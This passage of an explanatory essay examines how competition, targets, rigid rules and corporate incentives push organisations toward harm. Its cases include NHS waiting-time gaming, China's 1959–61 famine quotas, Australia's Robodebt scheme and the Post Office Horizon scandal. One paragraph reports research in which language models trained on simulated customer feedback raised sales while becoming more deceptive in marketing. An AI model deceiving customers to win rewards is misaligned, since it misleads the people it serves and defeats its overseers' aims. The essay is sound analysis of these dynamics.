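Comparing the top left with the bottom right reproduces the original result almost exactly, but most of the difference comes from repetition. This is partly because Bartling and colleagues, following the original study, classified people in the ten-round conditions by the lowest amount they accepted in any round, so a single lapse could determine how someone was classified. When they used each person's median instead, the figures were 57.1 percent for those deciding alone and 56.6 percent for those bargaining. These are still higher than in a single round, perhaps because people who behave well in one round feel entitled to behave worse in another.

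The experiment had about 100 decision-makers in each condition, so it could easily have missed a market effect of ten percentage points. Its researchers also say they have not shown markets to be harmless. The experiment does show that the mouse experiment cannot separate the effect of a market from the effect of repetition.

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, examined how much such results depend on the design of the experiment. They invited independent research teams to propose ways of testing whether competition affects moral behaviour, and randomly assigned about 18,000 online participants to 45 of the proposed designs. Combining the results, they found a small harmful effect. But the effect varied between designs by much more than chance would explain, so a researcher who ran only one of the experiments could have reached a misleading conclusion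 without making any mistake.

The evidence therefore suggests that competition makes people behave slightly worse on average, and that the effect depends heavily on the situation. This is modest support for the claim that markets corrupt people. But even if competition had no effect on how individuals behave, selection could still fill an industry with harmful practices by changing which firms are large.

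Batu El and James Zou (2025, discussed in Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*) tested a related process in language models by training them on feedback from simulated customers, voters and social-media users. In the sales task, a 6.3 percent rise in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Training could reinforce the deception without anyone wanting it. Real customers might have reacted differently from the simulated ones.

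### What holds competitors back

Reputation can make restraint profitable when the same competitors meet repeatedly. Suppose two fishing fleets both hold back until either one cheats, after which both fish hard in every season. A fleet that cheats gains 2 once (8 instead of 6) and then loses 3 in every later season (3 instead of 6). If the chance of another season is always *p*, the expected number of later seasons is *p*/(1 − *p*). Holding back is more profitable if 3*p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than 2, which means *p* is above 40 percent.

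Retaliation works less well among a thousand fish farms, because a farmer who pollutes to punish one cheat also harms everyone else. Customers can punish a firm by buying elsewhere, but only if they find out what it did. Repeated dealing can also help competitors cooperate against the public by keeping their prices high together, which competition law tries to prevent.

Law can change what competitors gain from harmful conduct, but the effect depends on how the rule is designed. For years, regulators of the Alaskan halibut fishery limited the total catch but not each boat's share, so boats raced for the fish. By the early 1990s, crews were catching most of a year's fish in a few openings of about a day each, sometimes in dangerous weather. In 1995, the government gave each owner a fixed share of the catch. Owners no longer lost fish to rivals by waiting, and the season lengthened to about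 eight months.

People who share a resource sometimes write such rules themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined many cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990) and disputed the common view that only state control or private ownership could prevent overuse. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best places to set their nets. Through a local cooperative, they spent about a decade working out a system of turns. Every September they draw lots for named fishing spots. Each day, every boat moves one spot east until January, then one spot west until May, so everyone gets a chance at the best places as the fish migrate. The system is easy to enforce because the fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will be there to object if someone else takes it.

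Since 1517, the Swiss village of Törbel has forbidden villagers to send more cows to the common summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. Ostrom found that in lasting arrangements like this one, users tend to know who has a right to the resource, take part in making the rules, and either monitor its use themselves or hire people who answer to them. Penalties usually start small and increase for repeat offenders, so one lapse doesn't destroy the agreement.

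Ostrom looked for arrangements that had lasted, so the successes she found show that self-government is possible but not how common it is. Her cases were also fairly small, with 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on the resource. She also described failures, including one at Bodrum, also on the Turkish coast, where small boats competed with large trawlers and tourist charter boats. The groups had little in common, newcomers kept arriving, and a cooperative that tried to mediate between the small boats and the trawlers failed.

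## How targets and career incentives turn an agency away from its purpose

A tax office or an ambulance service has no rival ready to take over its work, so competition explains little about how it goes wrong. Its staff answer to superiors who control their pay, promotion and budgets but see only part of what they do. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because it is hard to get someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interest rather than their own. How well the agency serves the public depends on what its officials want and what their superiors can observe.

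### Do officials maximise their budgets?

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen assumed that agency heads try to get the largest budget they can, because a bigger budget tends to bring them more pay, power and prestige. He argued that they often succeed because the agency is the only supplier of its service and, unlike the politicians who pay for it, knows what the service costs.

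Suppose a government would pay 99.50 for the first safety inspection of the year and 1 less for each further one, and each inspection costs 60. The government should buy 40 inspections, which would leave it 800 better off. But an agency that hides its costs can offer 80 inspections for 4,800 or none. Eighty inspections are worth 4,800 to the government, so it has no reason to refuse, although the last one is worth only about 20. The agency then carries out twice as many inspections as it should, and the government loses the whole gain of 800.

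Officials often ask for more money, but the evidence for the rest of the theory is weak. In a 1989 study of American federal agencies, the economists Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found at most a weak link between an agency's growth and its employees' salaries. Legislators can also demand cost figures and amend a proposal, so they rarely face an all-or-nothing choice. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued in 1991 that senior officials gain little from money their agency passes on to others, and that many would rather do interesting work in a small office close to the minister. His account fits Britain after 1988, when ministries moved most of their staff into separate agencies without much resistance from senior officials. Niskanen later changed the theory, arguing that officials try to maximise only the part of the budget they can spend as they like.

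The goals officials pursue therefore seem to depend on how their careers and pay work. Superiors can influence officials by rewarding results, but to do so they have to find results they can measure.

### From a purpose to a target

Suppose a ministry wants its job centres to help people into lasting work. It can't wait years to see which jobs last, so it counts how many people each centre places in a job every month. This count is a proxy, and it may be a fairly good one while nothing depends on it. The ministry then ties managers' bonuses to the count. Staff start to focus on people who would soon have found work anyway, while those who need months of training wait. A job that ends after six weeks counts as much as one that lasts, and if the person returns and finds another, the centre can count both. The monthly count rises although nobody has falsified anything, and the ministry may raise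 the target because the scheme seems to be working.

The economist Charles Goodhart described this danger when writing about British attempts to control inflation through the money supply. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes Goodhart's law that any stable pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". In the example, placements and lasting jobs were correlated until the ministry began to pay for placements. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

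The psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law in 1979. He wrote that the more a quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making, the more subject it will be to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's law is about a measure losing its value as information. Campbell added that the work itself may get worse, as it does for the people waiting for training.

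The work can suffer even if the measure remains informative. An article in Education Next, an American education journal, considers schools that all spend three weeks preparing pupils for a test. Because every school loses the same time, differences in scores still reflect differences in learning. But the preparation builds few lasting skills, and an official who checked only whether scores still matched achievement would not notice the lost time.

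### How strongly to reward what can be measured

Suppose an official has ten hours to divide between a task her superiors measure and one they don't. Each task produces a result equal to the square root of the hours she spends on it, so the first hours do the most good. The public value of her work is the sum of the two results.

| Hours on measured task | Hours on unmeasured task | Measured result | Public value |
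|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

An even split gives the highest public value, 4.47. If a bonus draws all ten hours to the measured task, the measured result rises by 41 percent, but the public value falls by 29 percent, to 3.16. Most of this loss comes from the last two hours moved. Moving three hours from an even split to the measured task raises the measured result by 26 percent and lowers the public value by 5 percent. For an official who starts with only one hour on the measured task, a bonus that moves her to an even split raises the public value. The measured result improves at every step down the table, so a superior who sees only that column can't tell whether the target is helping.

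The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how strong the reward should be. They used the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would make teachers neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Suppose a school can measure the teaching of basic skills perfectly and the teaching of reasoning not at all. In a simple case of their model, the best reward for a little more work on basic skills is

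reward = *B*₁ − *s* × *B*₂

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more work on basic skills and on reasoning, respectively, and *s* is how much work on reasoning each extra unit of work on basic skills displaces. If an hour on basic skills is worth 10, an hour on reasoning is worth 12, and each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on reasoning, the best reward is 10 − 6 = 4. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −2. That would mean paying teachers to lower their pupils' scores, so the school should pay nothing for scores, even though the test is perfectly accurate. If work on one skill makes it easier to teach the other, *s* is negative and the reward should be above 10.

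Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to homeowners, who rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common. Suppose a builder doesn't mind how he divides his time, and the job is worthless if he ignores the qualities the owner can't measure. Any bonus for speed would then lead him to ignore them, so a fixed fee is better. This assumes that people will do some work without extra pay. That seems reasonable for many nurses and teachers, but a fixed wage would do little to motivate someone who does only what earns a bonus.

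An employer can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the measurable tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the rest to another on a fixed wage. Separating the tasks doesn't prevent cheating, however. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

### Waiting times in the English health service

The National Health Service (NHS) in England tied strong rewards to measured results on a large scale. From 2001, the government published an annual star rating for each NHS trust, the local organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets and gave the most weight to a few key ones. Managers whose trusts did badly risked public shame and losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror". Scotland, Wales and Northern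 Ireland had no such ratings, which makes them a useful comparison.

Reported performance in England improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004, although more people were using the service. At the end of March 2003, almost no one on the list for planned hospital treatment in England had waited more than a year, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. Ambulance services had been supposed since 1996 to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 percent. After this became a key target for the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 percent. The target had existed for years, so the rewards and penalties probably caused the improvement.

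Some of the improvement came from gaming, which Bevan and Hood define to include "hitting the target and missing the point". Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed those ambulances from reaching other patients. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waits. One trust met a target for moving patients from trolleys to beds by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours, and in many areas patients could not book further ahead than that.

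In the most serious case, a major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number is probably higher.

Bevan and Hood could identify gaming because they had evidence besides the trusts' own totals. The number of ambulance calls should fall gradually as response times get longer, but some records showed a spike at the eight-minute target, which strongly suggests that staff had changed slightly longer times to meet it. Inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance trusts. Auditors spot-checked 41 hospital trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three.

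Patient surveys provided another check. In 2004–05, the official figures showed 96 percent of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients reported this, up from 69 percent two years earlier. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but their answers suggest that the service got faster and still met the four-hour target less often than the official figures show. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the data.

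### The case for keeping targets

Long waits had been a chronic problem in the NHS for 40 years before the star ratings. When no one measures waits, patients may be the only people who know how long they are, and a manager loses nothing by ignoring those patients. Good intentions do not always solve this. In the 1990s, the Bristol Royal Infirmary had a very high death rate in children's heart surgery. Its staff did not try to conceal the evidence, and the official inquiry found that they were neither bad nor uncaring, but the deaths continued long enough to become a national scandal.

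Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A later inquiry recommended a statistical method for monitoring deaths. Applied to the historical records, it would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood use this case to illustrate both the value and the limits of measurement. If Shipman had known how many deaths would trigger an investigation, he could probably have stayed below that number.

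Bevan and Hood therefore want to make targets harder to game rather than abolish them. Soviet planners had found this difficult. If they based next year's target on this year's output, factory managers had a reason to hold output down. According to one saying, a wise director fulfilled 105 percent of the plan but never 125. A single target for everyone avoids that problem, but the best performers can then let their standards slip. Bevan and Hood suggest leaving some uncertainty about how and when inspectors will measure performance, auditing the data properly and making unannounced visits. In American and Australian nursing homes, a member of staff usually gives visiting inspectors a useful tip.

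These remedies work only if people at the top want to find the problems. A government that has promised shorter waits has little reason to look for evidence that its figures are wrong. In the Soviet Union, the supervisors' own success depended on the same figures as the factories' success did, and supervisors often ignored or even encouraged gaming.

### The Chinese famine of 1959–61

The most extreme case comes from China, where officials could lose their careers for reporting bad news. In 1958, Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country rapidly. The famine that followed killed mostly peasants. The demographer Ansley Coale estimated at least 16.5 million deaths, the demographer Judith Banister 30 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter as many as 45 million.

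By then, the state controlled the whole food supply. Peasants worked on collective farms and ate in communal kitchens. The government banned private trade in grain and stopped peasants from moving elsewhere. After each harvest, it took grain to feed the cities, build up reserves and pay for foreign machinery.

*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016), a preliminary draft, describes how Chinese officials came to exaggerate their harvests. In early 1958, Mao attacked cautious colleagues as conservatives and promoted enthusiasts, so local officials had good reason to report enormous harvests. In June, a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield equal to about 15 tonnes a hectare. By late September, the highest wheat claim was about 64 tonnes. For rice, Guangdong province claimed about 450 tonnes a hectare, some sixty times China's average yield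 today. All 22 provinces in the paper's table exaggerated their total output for the year, from 13 percent in Jilin to 308 percent in Shandong.

The leaders in Beijing began to worry about what to do with so much grain. In 1959, the area sown with grain fell by about 10 percent and net grain exports reached a record 4.16 million tons, even as the harvest shrank. The leaders had few ways to check the reports they received. They had closed the grain markets, so prices could not rise and reveal a shortage. They also controlled the newspapers, and when they toured the countryside, local officials typically staged what they saw.

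Fan and colleagues used grain shipments to infer who knew about the famine. The central government decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials could return some of the collected grain to hungry villages. In 1959, provincial officials were already returning more grain where the famine was worse, but the central government did not systematically reduce its demands on the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that the central government was largely unaware of the famine for two years, although the pattern would look the same if its leaders had heard warnings and refused to believe them. There was at least one warning. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the possibility of famine at a meeting, and Mao dismissed him.

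Statistical evidence that career incentives increased the deaths is less secure. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) attributed about 17 percent of the excess death rate to the political rank of provincial leaders, which it linked to how much grain the leaders collected. But the American Political Science Review, which published the study, has since warned that it may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable. Kung's later study, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), compared officials ranked just above and just below the cutoff for full membership of the party's Central Committee, and again reported that status affected how much grain they collected.

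In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) emphasise how the government set its grain quotas. They found that after the government took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural areas still had about 2,300 calories a day per person. They estimated that people needed an average of 804 to survive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth. The shortage must therefore have been very uneven. Death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more grain per person.

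Their explanation is that the government fixed each area's quota in advance, based on harvests from two or more years earlier, and took a larger share from productive areas. In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food. One year in five, on average, the harvest is 20 percent below normal. The government sets quotas that would give each place about 134 tons on average, and does not change them when the harvest is poor.

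| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Poor harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Quota taken every year | 106 | 29 | – |
| Food left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Food left in a poor year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a poor year, the country grows 336 tons of grain and needs only 300, but people in Region A go hungry. Region A is the more fertile one, so it loses more grain when the harvest falls by 20 percent, yet its quota stays the same. If the government adjusted the quotas after the harvest, each place could have 112 tons.

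Meng and colleagues tested this explanation with data from 19 provinces. Since the official harvest figures were unreliable, they estimated each harvest from weather, land and rural population. Death rates rose where the harvest fell well short of what the government would have expected from past output. By a rough calculation, the inflexible quotas account for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths, so many of the deaths had other causes, including the policies of the Great Leap Forward itself.

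Exaggerated reports made the quotas worse by raising the government's expectations. Meng and colleagues argue that inflexibility was still essential to the disaster, because a government that adjusted its quotas after the harvest would have taken less. But it would have needed to know the true size of the harvest. They also suggest that fixed quotas suited a government that distrusted its officials, since a local leader could not change them by lying about that year's crop. Fixing the quotas for this reason also left the government unable to respond when the crop failed.

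After the famine, the government kept the quota system but took much less grain. Its share of the harvest fell from almost 30 percent in 1960 to about 10 percent in 1965, and stayed below 20 percent for the next two decades. Output per person later fell by 5 to 10 percent several times, but China did not have another famine.

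## How rules and divided responsibility harm individuals

China's grain quotas left people hungry because the government set them without knowing how large the harvest would be. A bureaucracy can similarly harm individuals when its staff apply a general rule to someone it doesn't fit and none of them has the power to make an exception.

### How an office decides a case

Suppose Maria applies for help with her rent. One clerk enters her income, address and household in a file. Another uses the file to classify her as a single adult without children. Under the rules, people in that category get 200 a month and parents get 400, so a manager approves 200. But Maria's two nephews live with her for most of the week while their mother works nights, and the form has space only for her own children. Each official has done the job correctly, yet Maria gets half as much as a parent with the same expenses.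 When she complains, the clerk cannot change the rule, and she never meets the people who wrote it.

The sociologist Max Weber explained in *Economy and Society* (1922) why this way of deciding was still an advance. In many earlier states, officials bought their posts or received them as favours, and lived on the fees they collected. A modern official qualifies for the job, draws a salary, keeps written records and decides "without regard for persons". A landowner and a labourer with the same facts in their files should get the same answer, and both can predict it. Weber compared the advantage of bureaucracy over older administration to that of a machine over handwork. But in 1918 he also called bureaucracy a "living machine" and feared that it might one day leave people powerless.

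The impartiality that Weber described protects Maria from a clerk who dislikes her, but it also means that a sympathetic clerk can't count the nephews.

Robert Merton, an American sociologist, examined how such work affects officials in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). An office needs staff who follow rules reliably, so it trains and rewards them for doing so. In time, they start treating the rules as ends in themselves, which Merton called the displacement of goals. They then apply the rules even to cases that nobody imagined when writing them, and the office fails in those cases because of the same habits that make it efficient in general.

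Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole in 1929. American officials refused him citizenship because he had not lived in the United States for five continuous years. He had been away on Byrd's expedition, which sailed under the American flag. This kind of failure can happen without any target or bonus, because officials usually risk nothing by applying a rule to the wrong case but may have to defend an exception.

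Even an official who remembers a rule's purpose can act only on what she knows, most of which comes from the file. James Scott, whose idea of legibility Farrell borrowed, began *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with German foresters who valued a forest by the timber it would yield. From the late eighteenth century, they replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which were easy to count and cut. The first crop grew well, but later ones were often much poorer, because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and other species that kept the soil fertile, none of which appeared in their tables.

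A person can at least object to errors in her record. But Scott observed that an error in an official document can have more power, and last longer, than an unrecorded truth, because courts and clerks act on the document.

### How responsibility disappears

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody". In *On Violence* (1970), she argued that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, bureaucracy is the most tyrannical kind, because no one is left who can be asked to answer for what it does. She still held individual officials responsible. In a 1964 essay, she pointed out that a court rejects a defendant's plea that he was only a cog in a machine and asks why he became a cog and stayed one.

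In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, uses the term "accountability sink" for a procedure that produces decisions nobody can change on request. For example, an airline passenger who has lost her seat complains to the gate attendant. He is only passing on the result of a company policy, so it seems unfair to blame him, and the managers who set the policy never hear the complaint. Davies argues that people are accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

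Accountability sinks also have good uses. People have no reason to bribe a clerk who cannot waive a fee, and fixed rules let an organization handle more cases than its managers could consider in person. Accountability sinks become dangerous when the rule is wrong and the people it harms cannot reach anyone who could correct it.

### The Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a rule of this kind to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), heard 115 witnesses. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

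The Department of Human Services, which paid social security benefits, had for some years compared the income people reported to it with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch did not prove that someone had been overpaid, so each year staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if questions remained, asked the employer for details of their pay.

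Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three past years, mostly without involving its staff. It wrote to the person, telling her to go online and explain the difference. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain it or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the program divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given. If the average was more than she could earn without losing benefit, the program recorded an overpayment. The department demanded the money back and could add a 10 percent penalty. It deducted debts from current benefits, seized tax refunds and used debt collectors.

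People now had to prove that they owed nothing, for periods as far back as five years, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months and some employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. It also sent many letters to old addresses. Only about 40 percent of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have expected averaging to decide most cases.

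### How averaging created a false debt

Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest. He claims benefit only while he is out of work and reports his income truthfully. Australian benefits fall gradually as income rises. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100.

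His employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Divided by 26 fortnights, this comes to A$1,000 each.

| Australian dollars per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | 2,000 | 0 |
| Pay after averaging | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit he received | 0 | 600 |
| Benefit the program would allow | – | 150 |
| False overpayment | – | 450 |

On an income of A$1,000, he would lose half of A$900, or A$450, and keep A$150 of his benefit. The program therefore records an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights he was out of work, a total of A$5,850. The penalty raises this to A$6,435, but he owes nothing because he had no income in any fortnight for which he claimed.

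Averaging would have been accurate if he had earned the same amount every fortnight, or if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, but employers had to state only the financial year. Averaging also does no harm to someone who earns very little. One fortnight's pay of A$2,000 averages A$77 a fortnight over the year, which is below the A$100 limit. People who moved between substantial work and none were most at risk. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the Royal Commission, writes in an Austaxpolicy article that students were also at risk, because the academic and tax years do not coincide. Australian law avoided the problem by basing benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, so that help arrived when people needed it.

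### Who warned the government

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful. A proposal sent to ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need new legislation. The version sent to the cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method for assessing income would not change. It still projected A$1.1 billion in savings, and the cabinet approved it.

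In September 2016, the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. In December, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister to explain why averaging produced errors. By January 2017, the media were running many stories about false debts, including one about a young man's suicide. The department's own figures showed that 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those in the online scheme, had debts based on averaging. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point. Instead, ministers defended it as a way to recover taxpayers' money from the undeserving.

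Several independent bodies could have stopped the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, began to examine it in early 2017. Social Services gave him a new legal opinion that accepted averaging as a last resort. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials produced the 2014 opinion but falsely told him that the scheme had since changed to meet the concerns raised there. In April he reported that the scheme was calculating accurate debts from the available information, and ministers used his report to answer critics.

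People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some of its members ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The department followed these rulings in the individual cases, but it neither appealed them nor changed the rule. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, so other people with false debts had little chance of learning about them. This fits Davies's account closely, because someone who understood the system well enough to appeal could get her own debt cancelled without helping anyone else.

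In August 2018, an outside law firm told Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. Nobody had the draft finalised, and nobody acted on it.

Two court cases ended the scheme. In the first, Human Services recalculated the woman's debt as zero rather than defend averaging before a judge. On the advice of government lawyers, it also sought the opinion of the Solicitor-General, who concluded in September 2019 that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government settled the second case on that basis. On 19 November 2019, a minister announced that the department would stop raising debts solely from averaged income.

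### Repayment and blame

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020, it announced it would refund this money and cancel the unpaid debts.

Compensation for the harm has taken longer. People received about A$112 million in 2022, according to *New robodebt class action settlement* by Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services. In June 2026, Beach approved a further A$475 million. Lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start payments in mid-2028 for people who want an individual assessment. About 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's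 largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), so the average payment will be no more than A$3,800. SBS puts the total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion. This is roughly the sum of the false debts and the two settlements, so most of it seems to be money the government was never entitled to.

Beach wrote that no sum could make up for the suffering, and that there were many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of such a death.

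The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that one official had intentionally misled Social Services staff during preparation of the 2015 cabinet proposal and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four. It did not refer anyone to prosecutors, because key admissions from its investigation could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

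Investigators could name people who had deceived others, so Robodebt was only partly an emergent harm and only partly "rule by Nobody". But the deception worked because so many other people did only their own part. Human Services ran the scheme, Social Services was responsible for the policy, the tribunal ruled on one case at a time, and debt collectors pursued amounts that other people had given them.

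### The British Post Office

The Post Office scandal in Britain also began with false figures. From 1999, the Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, sometimes showed money missing from branches when none was. The Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them, while English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. In the first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, the retired judge Wyn Williams found that about 1,000 people had been prosecuted and convicted, and that there was a "real possibility" of a causal link between Horizon and 13 suicides, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. He also found that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew the original system could make errors. According to City AM's *Post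 Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, managers at the Post Office and at Fujitsu, which developed Horizon, kept saying that its data were accurate. By the end of January 2026, victims had received about £1.44 billion, but The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer. Police have interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest and hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

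### What the software added

Robodebt's central calculation was a division that a clerk could have done on paper. The department had used averages before, in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. In 2015, staff ran an early version of the scheme by hand and raised debts from the tax office's figures when people did not respond. Officials and ministers accepted an average as proof, made people disprove it and continued despite warnings.

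The software mainly increased the scale. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, staff would have reviewed about 87,000 files between July 2015 and November 2019, a fifth of the number of people who received unlawful demands. Automation also removed the compliance officer, who might have noticed that a man had been out of work for half the year. The program also added new errors, as it sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

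Software errors did more of the initial damage in Horizon than in Robodebt, because Horizon reported losses that had never happened. The Post Office then decided to treat those losses as real and to prosecute. Better programming could have prevented the false reports, but Robodebt would have billed the man in the example A$6,435 even if its software had had no errors.

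## How a corporation pursues an aim its members may not share

Most people who work for a large company do not own it and have no particular wish to make its owners richer. Yet a company can pursue profit for decades while its entire staff changes, because its legal form and pay arrangements give people reasons to work towards a goal few of them may share.

### From the shareholders to the factory floor

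Suppose a company makes paint. The company is a legal person, so it owns the factory and owes money to the suppliers, while its shareholders do not. Shareholders are entitled to part of any profit the company pays out and can usually vote to elect the directors. The directors appoint the chief executive and set her pay, and she and her managers hire everyone else. A shareholder can't give orders in the factory but can sell her shares without interrupting production.

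Most shareholders want their shares to rise in value, so the directors promise the chief executive a bonus if profits grow. She sets a profit target for each division, the head of one division limits a factory's costs, and the factory manager tells a supervisor to spend less on waste solvent disposal. The supervisor may never think about the share price, but his bonus now depends on the disposal bill, which he can lower by wasting less solvent or by pouring some down the drain.

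The disposal bill is a proxy measure for profit. Unlike the ministry in the job-centre example, the paint company may gain when its staff game the measure, because it does not pay for damage to the river.

### Managers with aims of their own

The people in this chain also want things for themselves, which creates the same delegation problem that ministries have with their agencies. *Theory of the Firm* (1976), by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, analyses the corporate version. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls it the classic paper on the subject.

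Their argument starts with a founder who owns all of his company. Suppose he is considering a grand new head office that would cost $1 million and give him as much pleasure as $400,000 in cash. As sole owner he bears the whole cost, so he doesn't build it. If he sells 70 percent of the shares and stays in charge, only $300,000 of the cost falls on him, and building the office becomes worthwhile for him. He gains $100,000 and the other shareholders lose $700,000.

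Investors who foresee this will pay $700,000 less for their shares. The founder then bears the full cost and would be better off if he could convince investors that he won't build the office, so he has a reason to accept outside auditors or limits on his spending. Jensen and Meckling used the term "agency costs" for the total of what owners spend on watching managers, what managers spend on reassuring owners, and the waste that remains.

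Companies try to reduce this waste by tying managers' pay to profits or the share price. That brings managers' interests closer to the shareholders', but it does nothing for people outside the company.

### Does the law require maximum profit?

People often claim that the law forces companies to make as much profit as they can, usually citing a 1919 case. The Dodge brothers, who owned shares in the Ford Motor Company, sued because Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends and wanted to spend the money on expansion and cheaper cars. The Michigan Supreme Court stated that a business exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered Ford to pay a dividend of about $19 million. But it let him go ahead with the expansion, because judges are not business experts.

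American courts generally presume that directors are acting in the company's best interests, and anyone who claims otherwise has to prove it. Directors can therefore spend money on safety, wages or the environment if they can plausibly argue that shareholders will benefit in the long run. Kuipers suggests that a company with land in coastal cities could justify large investments in fighting climate change.

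The law is stricter when control of a company is at stake. In 1985, a Delaware court allowed a board resisting a hostile takeover to consider effects on employees, customers and the community. A year later, it ruled that once the sale of a company is inevitable, its directors must get the highest price for shareholders. In 2010, another Delaware court ruled against the founders of the classified-advertising site Craigslist, who had protected its culture at the expense of a shareholder, eBay.

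Kuipers concludes from these cases that a company may legally consider people other than its shareholders, as long as it can justify doing so by the shareholders' long-term interests. The everyday pressure to maximise profit comes less from judges than from bonuses, impatient investors and the threat of a takeover.

### How limited liability shifts losses to outsiders

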